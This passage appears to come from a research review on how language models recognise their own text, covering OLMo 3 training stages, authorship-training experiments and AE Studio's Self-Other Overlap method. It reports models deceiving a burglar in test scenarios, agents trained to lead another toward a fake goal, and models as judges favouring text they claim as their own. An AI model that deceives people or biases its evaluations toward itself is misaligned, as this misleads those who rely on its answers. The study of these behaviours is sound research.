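OLMo 3 32B allows these stages to be compared because its developers released a version from each one. Asvin G. and Lindsey had each version read its own answers and those of the five large models from their main experiment, then compared the entropy of each version's predictions.

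| Version of OLMo 3 | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without chat formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After SFT | Lower entropy than on others' text | Higher entropy than on others' text |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower |
| After RLVR | Lower, with a slightly larger gap | Lower, with a larger gap |

Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that SFT creates a form of recognition that depends on the assistant's marker, DPO removes this dependence, and RLVR strengthens the recognition.

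One weakness of the comparison is that each version read its own answers, so the text changed along with the reader. If DPO made OLMo's answers plainer, any reader would find them easier to predict. Having all four versions read all four sets of answers would show whether this affected the results. The training stages also came in a fixed order, so almost any additional training could have caused the change after DPO.

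### Why training on other writers' text might be enough

It is puzzling that SFT has this effect. The assistant's turn contains someone else's answers throughout SFT, so a mechanism for recognising the model's own text would never improve the model's predictions during training.

Asvin G. and Lindsey tentatively suggest that SFT makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, and that this confidence then reinforces itself as the model reads its own unsurprising tokens. On this account, the model doesn't need to see its own text during training, because the feedback starts only afterwards.

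The cascade fits the result after SFT, which raises confidence only in the assistant's turn, but it doesn't explain why the effect then spreads to other turns. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training on preferences may generalise more widely than training on how well the model predicts a text.

RLVR is the only stage that fed OLMo's own outputs back to it, and it widened a gap that already existed. This suggests that the entropy effect doesn't require such feedback. Feedback could still matter, since RLVR came last and had less left to change. Asvin G. and Lindsey also leave open whether reinforcement learning could produce a different kind of recognition, which entropy might not reveal.

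Reading other people's text also supplies more correlated experience than one might expect. Suppose a network reads logs from two projects. In the first, "Please rerun the" continues with "suite" 90% of the time and "tests" 10% of the time, and in the second these figures are reversed. The network has learned both habits. If we drew a word from its predictions each time and compared it with the word in the log, we would find:

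| Logs | Log has "suite" when the network draws "suite" | Log has "suite" when the network draws "tests" | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First project | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Second project | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Both together | 82% | 18% | 0.64 |

Within each project, the network's choice doesn't affect what it reads. Across both projects, its choices are still correlated with the words in the logs, because both depend on the project. The associative account of mirror neurons requires correlated experience, whether or not one event causes the other.

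Pretraining could therefore link predicting a word with reading it, whoever wrote it. That would help a model match other people's words without helping it recognise its own. SFT then trains the model to produce words in just one role, which might explain why the first sign of self-recognition in OLMo appears only in that role. This is only an interpretation and, like the cascade, it doesn't predict what happened after DPO.

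### Training a model to claim its own text

St. Amand and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B on the authorship question itself. For each kind of task, they prepared 100 examples, half of them with the model's own text, and set a fifth aside to check progress. They then trained a small set of added weights so that the model would answer correctly. During this training, the model reads its own outputs as finished, labelled texts, and nothing it writes affects what it reads next.

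Training on one version of the test generally improved accuracy on the others. For example, training on pairs of texts also helped with single texts. Training on one kind of task usually helped with other kinds too, though the effect was smaller for programming and sometimes negative.

The models also preferred their own text more often after training, although nobody had trained them to judge quality. The median increase was 25 percentage points in pairwise tests and 7 points in individual ones.

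This rise may partly reflect a habit of giving the number of the model's own text, whatever the question. A model could have learned this because the pairwise questions about authorship and quality both show two responses and ask for "1" or "2". If it also chose its own text when asked which response was worse, that would show a habit rather than a preference for its own text.

A test with a different format provides some evidence against this explanation. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a set of 805 instructions that developers use to compare chatbots. St. Amand and colleagues had each trained model judge and rank every model's answers, including those from the judge's own untrained version. The table shows how many places, on average, a judge moved up the text it had learned to claim as its own.

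| Judge | Trained on pairs to claim its own text | Trained on single texts to claim its own | Trained on pairs to claim another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.76 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

These figures come from training on ordinary chatbot requests with the text in the user's turn. Other training conditions had weaker and less consistent effects. Llama moved its own answers down the ranking in five of seven conditions, even though it chose them more often when asked directly about quality. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that this could be noise or that such a small model has trouble applying a two-way decision to a ranking. Llama would probably also have this trouble if it had learned only a habit.

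### Learning the wrong identity

The last column of the table comes from training models to give false answers about authorship. GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim the text of Qwen 3.0 30B as its own, and Qwen learned to claim that of GPT-OSS 120B. St. Amand and colleagues wanted to know whether training had raised self-preference by changing which text the models took to be their own, or only by making them more sensitive to style. Both judges favoured the model whose text they had learned to claim, which sensitivity to style alone would not explain.

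This resembles the counter-mirror training in which people learned to move their little finger when they saw an index finger move. Both methods change the pairing and keep the material much the same. If a model can learn the wrong identity as easily as the right one, "mine" is an arbitrary label that training can attach to any recognisable style. If the right identity is easier to learn, the model must already have had some link between its writing and its reading.

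The ranking results don't settle this. GPT-OSS raised the text it had learned to falsely claim by more than its own, while Qwen raised its own text by more. The figures also measure how far a text rose, not how easily the model learned to claim it, and a text already near the top has little room to rise. The false identities also differed in difficulty, because the researchers gave Qwen the larger GPT-OSS model as a target after finding that Qwen could too easily tell the smaller one's text from its own.

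To compare the two identities fairly, researchers could count how many examples a model needs to reach 80% accuracy on each. The competing styles would have to be equally distinct, which a separate classifier could check.

Counter-mirror training also changed people's muscle responses, not just their answers to a question. The nearest equivalent in a language model would be its entropy. After GPT-OSS has learned to claim Qwen's text as its own, one could check whether its entropy is still lowest on text it wrote itself. It most likely would be, since answers about authorship seem to depend on a different mechanism.

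### Aligning a network that watches with one that acts

A model can learn from labels what to call its text. Another approach is to train internal states directly, so that producing an action and observing it lead to similar states. Zhu and colleagues found related representations in a video model and a separate robot-control model, then trained the two together with a loss that rewards similar internal states.

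Each training step uses $B$ pairs, each consisting of a video and a robot's execution of a task with the same instruction. Two linear maps convert the models' activations into lists of 1,024 numbers. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between video $i$ and execution $j$, which is 1 if their lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The alignment loss is

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

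The first fraction is the probability of picking the right execution for a video when more similar executions are more likely to be picked. The second is likewise the probability of picking the right video for an execution. The setting $\tau$, here 0.1, determines how much small differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

Suppose there are only two pairs, and a video of a robot taking a steak off a grill has a similarity of 0.5 with the matching execution and 0.3 with an execution of opening a drawer. The probability of the right choice is 88%, which gives a loss of 0.13 for this term. If the first similarity rises to 0.9, the probability is 99.8% and the loss is almost zero. The two lists still aren't identical, so each can contain some information that the other lacks.

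Zhu and colleagues added half of this loss to the models' ordinary training losses. They used 18 simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each for training and 25 new ones for testing. The video model's accuracy in naming the instruction rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, and the robot's success rate rose from 85.3% to 88.8%. The robot improved on 12 tasks and got worse on two. Sorting shapes, stacking blocks and stacking cups accounted for about 70% of its net gain.

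The robot's gain depended on how the researchers paired the examples. By default, they paired a video with any execution that had the same instruction, even if the objects were in different places. Pairing recordings of the same episode was no better overall. When they counted any two actions of the same class as a match, such as opening the top drawer and opening the bottom one, most of the gain disappeared and the success rate was 85.6% to 86.9%, depending on $\tau$.

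The loss therefore seems to help because of which actions it links, not just because it adds a constraint. Deliberately linking the wrong actions, as in counter-mirror training, would test this further. If the robot still improved, matching the actions would not be the reason.

Neither network had to learn the matches from its own experience, because the instructions supplied them. The videos also showed simulated robot demonstrations of the same tasks, so the method didn't have to match actions across different kinds of body. Deep Modality Blending Networks, which linked what a robot saw with how its own arm moved, relied less on such labels. Zhu and colleagues used separate networks for watching and acting, so their results can't show whether a single network with a shared code could still tell who was acting.

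### Making "you" and "Bob" look alike

AE Studio's *Self-Other Overlap* proposed training a model to have similar internal representations when it reasons about itself and about others, while preserving its performance. The idea comes from research linking such overlap in people's brains with empathy and altruism. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training would make language models less deceptive.

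In their main scenario, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object and another contains an expensive one. Both of them want to steal the expensive object. Bob asks where it is, and the researchers count it as deception if the model sends him to the room with the cheap one.

The training uses pairs of prompts. In one, the model intends to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob intends to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The researchers record the output of the attention step in one layer for both prompts and train the model to reduce the average squared difference:

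$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(a_k^{\text{self}} - a_k^{\text{other}}\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of activations. For two activations with values of 2 and 1 for the first prompt and 0 and 1 for the second, the loss would be (4 + 0)/2 = 2. No example specifies which room the model should suggest.

The researchers trained each of three models five times and tested each trained model on 250 versions of the scenario with new rooms and objects. They also tested on a treasure hunt and an escape room, which differed more from the training prompts. Before training, all three models were deceptive in at least 98% of cases in both of these scenarios.

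| Deceptive answers | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Escape room, after training | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |

Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. Scores on a general test of conversation stayed about the same for Mistral and fell by roughly 5% for the other two. (The abstract of a workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives Mistral's rates as 95.2% before and 15.9% after, so the starting rate probably depends on details of the test.)

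These are large effects for such brief training, but they may have little to do with honesty. When the model suggests a room to itself, the sensible choice is the one with the expensive object. A model that handles Bob's question the same way will send him there too, and that answer happens to be honest because the model and Bob have the same goal.

Changing the scenario could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the model wants a vase in the kitchen, and Bob asks where to find an umbrella, which is in the hall. An honest model would send him to the hall, while one that treated Bob as itself might send him to the kitchen. Training a model on pairs that involve two other people, such as Bob and Alice, would also help. If deception fell just as much, the overlap between self and other would not explain the drop.

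The measurements of overlap don't clearly support the proposed mechanism either. Across one type of layer, the difference between the two kinds of prompt fell by 27% in Mistral and 47% in CalmeRys. It didn't change in Gemma, although Gemma's deceptive answers fell by about 90 percentage points. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured Gemma's attention layers and found that the difference fell by about 30% there.

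Another experiment trained simple agents in a game with a real goal and a fake one. A blue agent knows which is which, and a red agent follows it. Blue earns a reward when red ends up near the fake goal, so it learns to lead red there. Overlap training made blue behave more like an agent without this reward.

In this experiment, the "self" input shows no other agent nearby, and the "other" input is the same except that red is in view. Reducing the difference between the resulting activations trains blue to respond less to red. If blue ignores red, it will tend to walk straight to the real goal, and this behaviour looks honest even if blue doesn't represent red as anything like itself.

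This would also explain why the researchers could tell deceptive agents from honest ones by their average overlap, with 100% accuracy when they averaged over at least 500 episodes. A deceptive agent has to react to red's position, so red's appearance changes its activations more.

### Does more overlap make it harder to tell self from other?

A model that represented itself and Bob identically everywhere couldn't tell them apart. It would fail at ordinary tasks, such as passing on the message "Tell Bob I'll be late", which requires keeping track of who will be late. Carauleanu and colleagues describe losing useful distinctions as a common concern about their method.

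In the test, the model and Bob have each seen the same object in a different place, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, while CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100% to 95.2%.

The distinction can survive because the loss applies to only one step in one layer. A language model adds the output of each step to a running total that already contains information about the earlier words. Later layers can therefore still receive information about whether the prompt said "you" or "Bob", even if this step no longer distinguishes between them.

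Two models scored 100% both times, so the test could have missed small losses. Its questions are also about the beliefs of someone named in the text, so a model could pass and still have become worse at recognising its own writing or at noticing that someone else had started its answer. Giving models the authorship tests of St. Amand and colleagues before and after overlap training would show whether this happens.

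The risk depends on the form of the loss. The overlap loss keeps falling until the two sets of activations are identical, and a layer could reach zero loss by producing the same output for every prompt. The alignment loss of Zhu and colleagues has less of this problem because it rewards different representations for actions that don't match, and it is nearly minimised before the representations of matching actions become identical. In the game, Carauleanu and colleagues added a second term that penalises changes in the agent's movements. They did not add such a term for the language models, but they expect larger experiments to include one.

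The need to preserve performance also limits how much the representations can overlap. If a task depends on knowing which agent is which, training for that task will separate the representations again. Developers who want both overlap and performance would have to decide which distinctions a model should keep.

### A proposed experiment on contingency

None of these methods isolates the contingency between what a system does and what it then sees, which is the decisive factor in the associative account. RLVR changes both the text a model reads and the model's influence over that text. The experiment proposed below aims to separate the two.

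A small network controls an on-screen figure that can wave, bow, jump or turn. At each step, the network picks one of four command codes at random. With probability $c$, the figure makes the commanded gesture, and otherwise it makes one of the four gestures at random. The network receives a record of its commands and the images that followed. Researchers train the network to fill in a hidden command or image.

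The probability of seeing a wave is $c + (1-c)/4$ after a command to wave and $(1-c)/4$ after any other command. The difference is $c$, so researchers can set the contingency directly. A fourth group would get a version of counter-mirror training, in which the command to wave always produces a bow, the command to bow always produces a jump, and so on.

| Group | Sees a wave after commanding it | Sees a wave after another command | Contingency | Sees a wave overall |
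|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1$ | 100% | 0% | 1 | 25% |
| $c = 0.5$ | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0.5 | 25% |
| $c = 0$ | 25% | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| Switched gestures | 0% | 33.3% | −0.33 | 25% |

All four groups issue the same commands and see the same gestures equally often. Random commands are important because, if the situation determined which gesture was appropriate, commands and images would be correlated even in a network with no influence over the figure, as in the two projects' logs. The same problem would make the experiment hard to run with ordinary text, since a copy of a language model tends to write what the model would have written anyway.

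To test action matching, researchers would show the network a different-looking figure from another angle and have it fill in the command that would produce the gesture. If the associative account is right, accuracy should rise with $c$ and stay at 25% when $c$ is 0, and the fourth group should learn the switched commands as quickly as the first group learns the true ones. If the fourth group learned more slowly, something in the network's design or earlier training must favour the true match.

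To test authorship recognition, they would show the network two identical figures, only one of which follows its commands, and train a simple classifier on the network's activations to identify that figure. It isn't obvious which group would do best. With $c = 1$, the network makes the sharpest predictions, so a gesture it didn't command should stand out most. But only networks with lower $c$ have seen gestures they didn't cause.

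Finally, the researchers would repeat the authorship test with recordings and hide the commands. The network could still match every gesture to a command, but this wouldn't show which figure's gestures were its own, because both figures look the same and make each gesture equally often. If matching and authorship recognition are separate abilities, the first group should still match well, but its authorship accuracy should fall to 50%.
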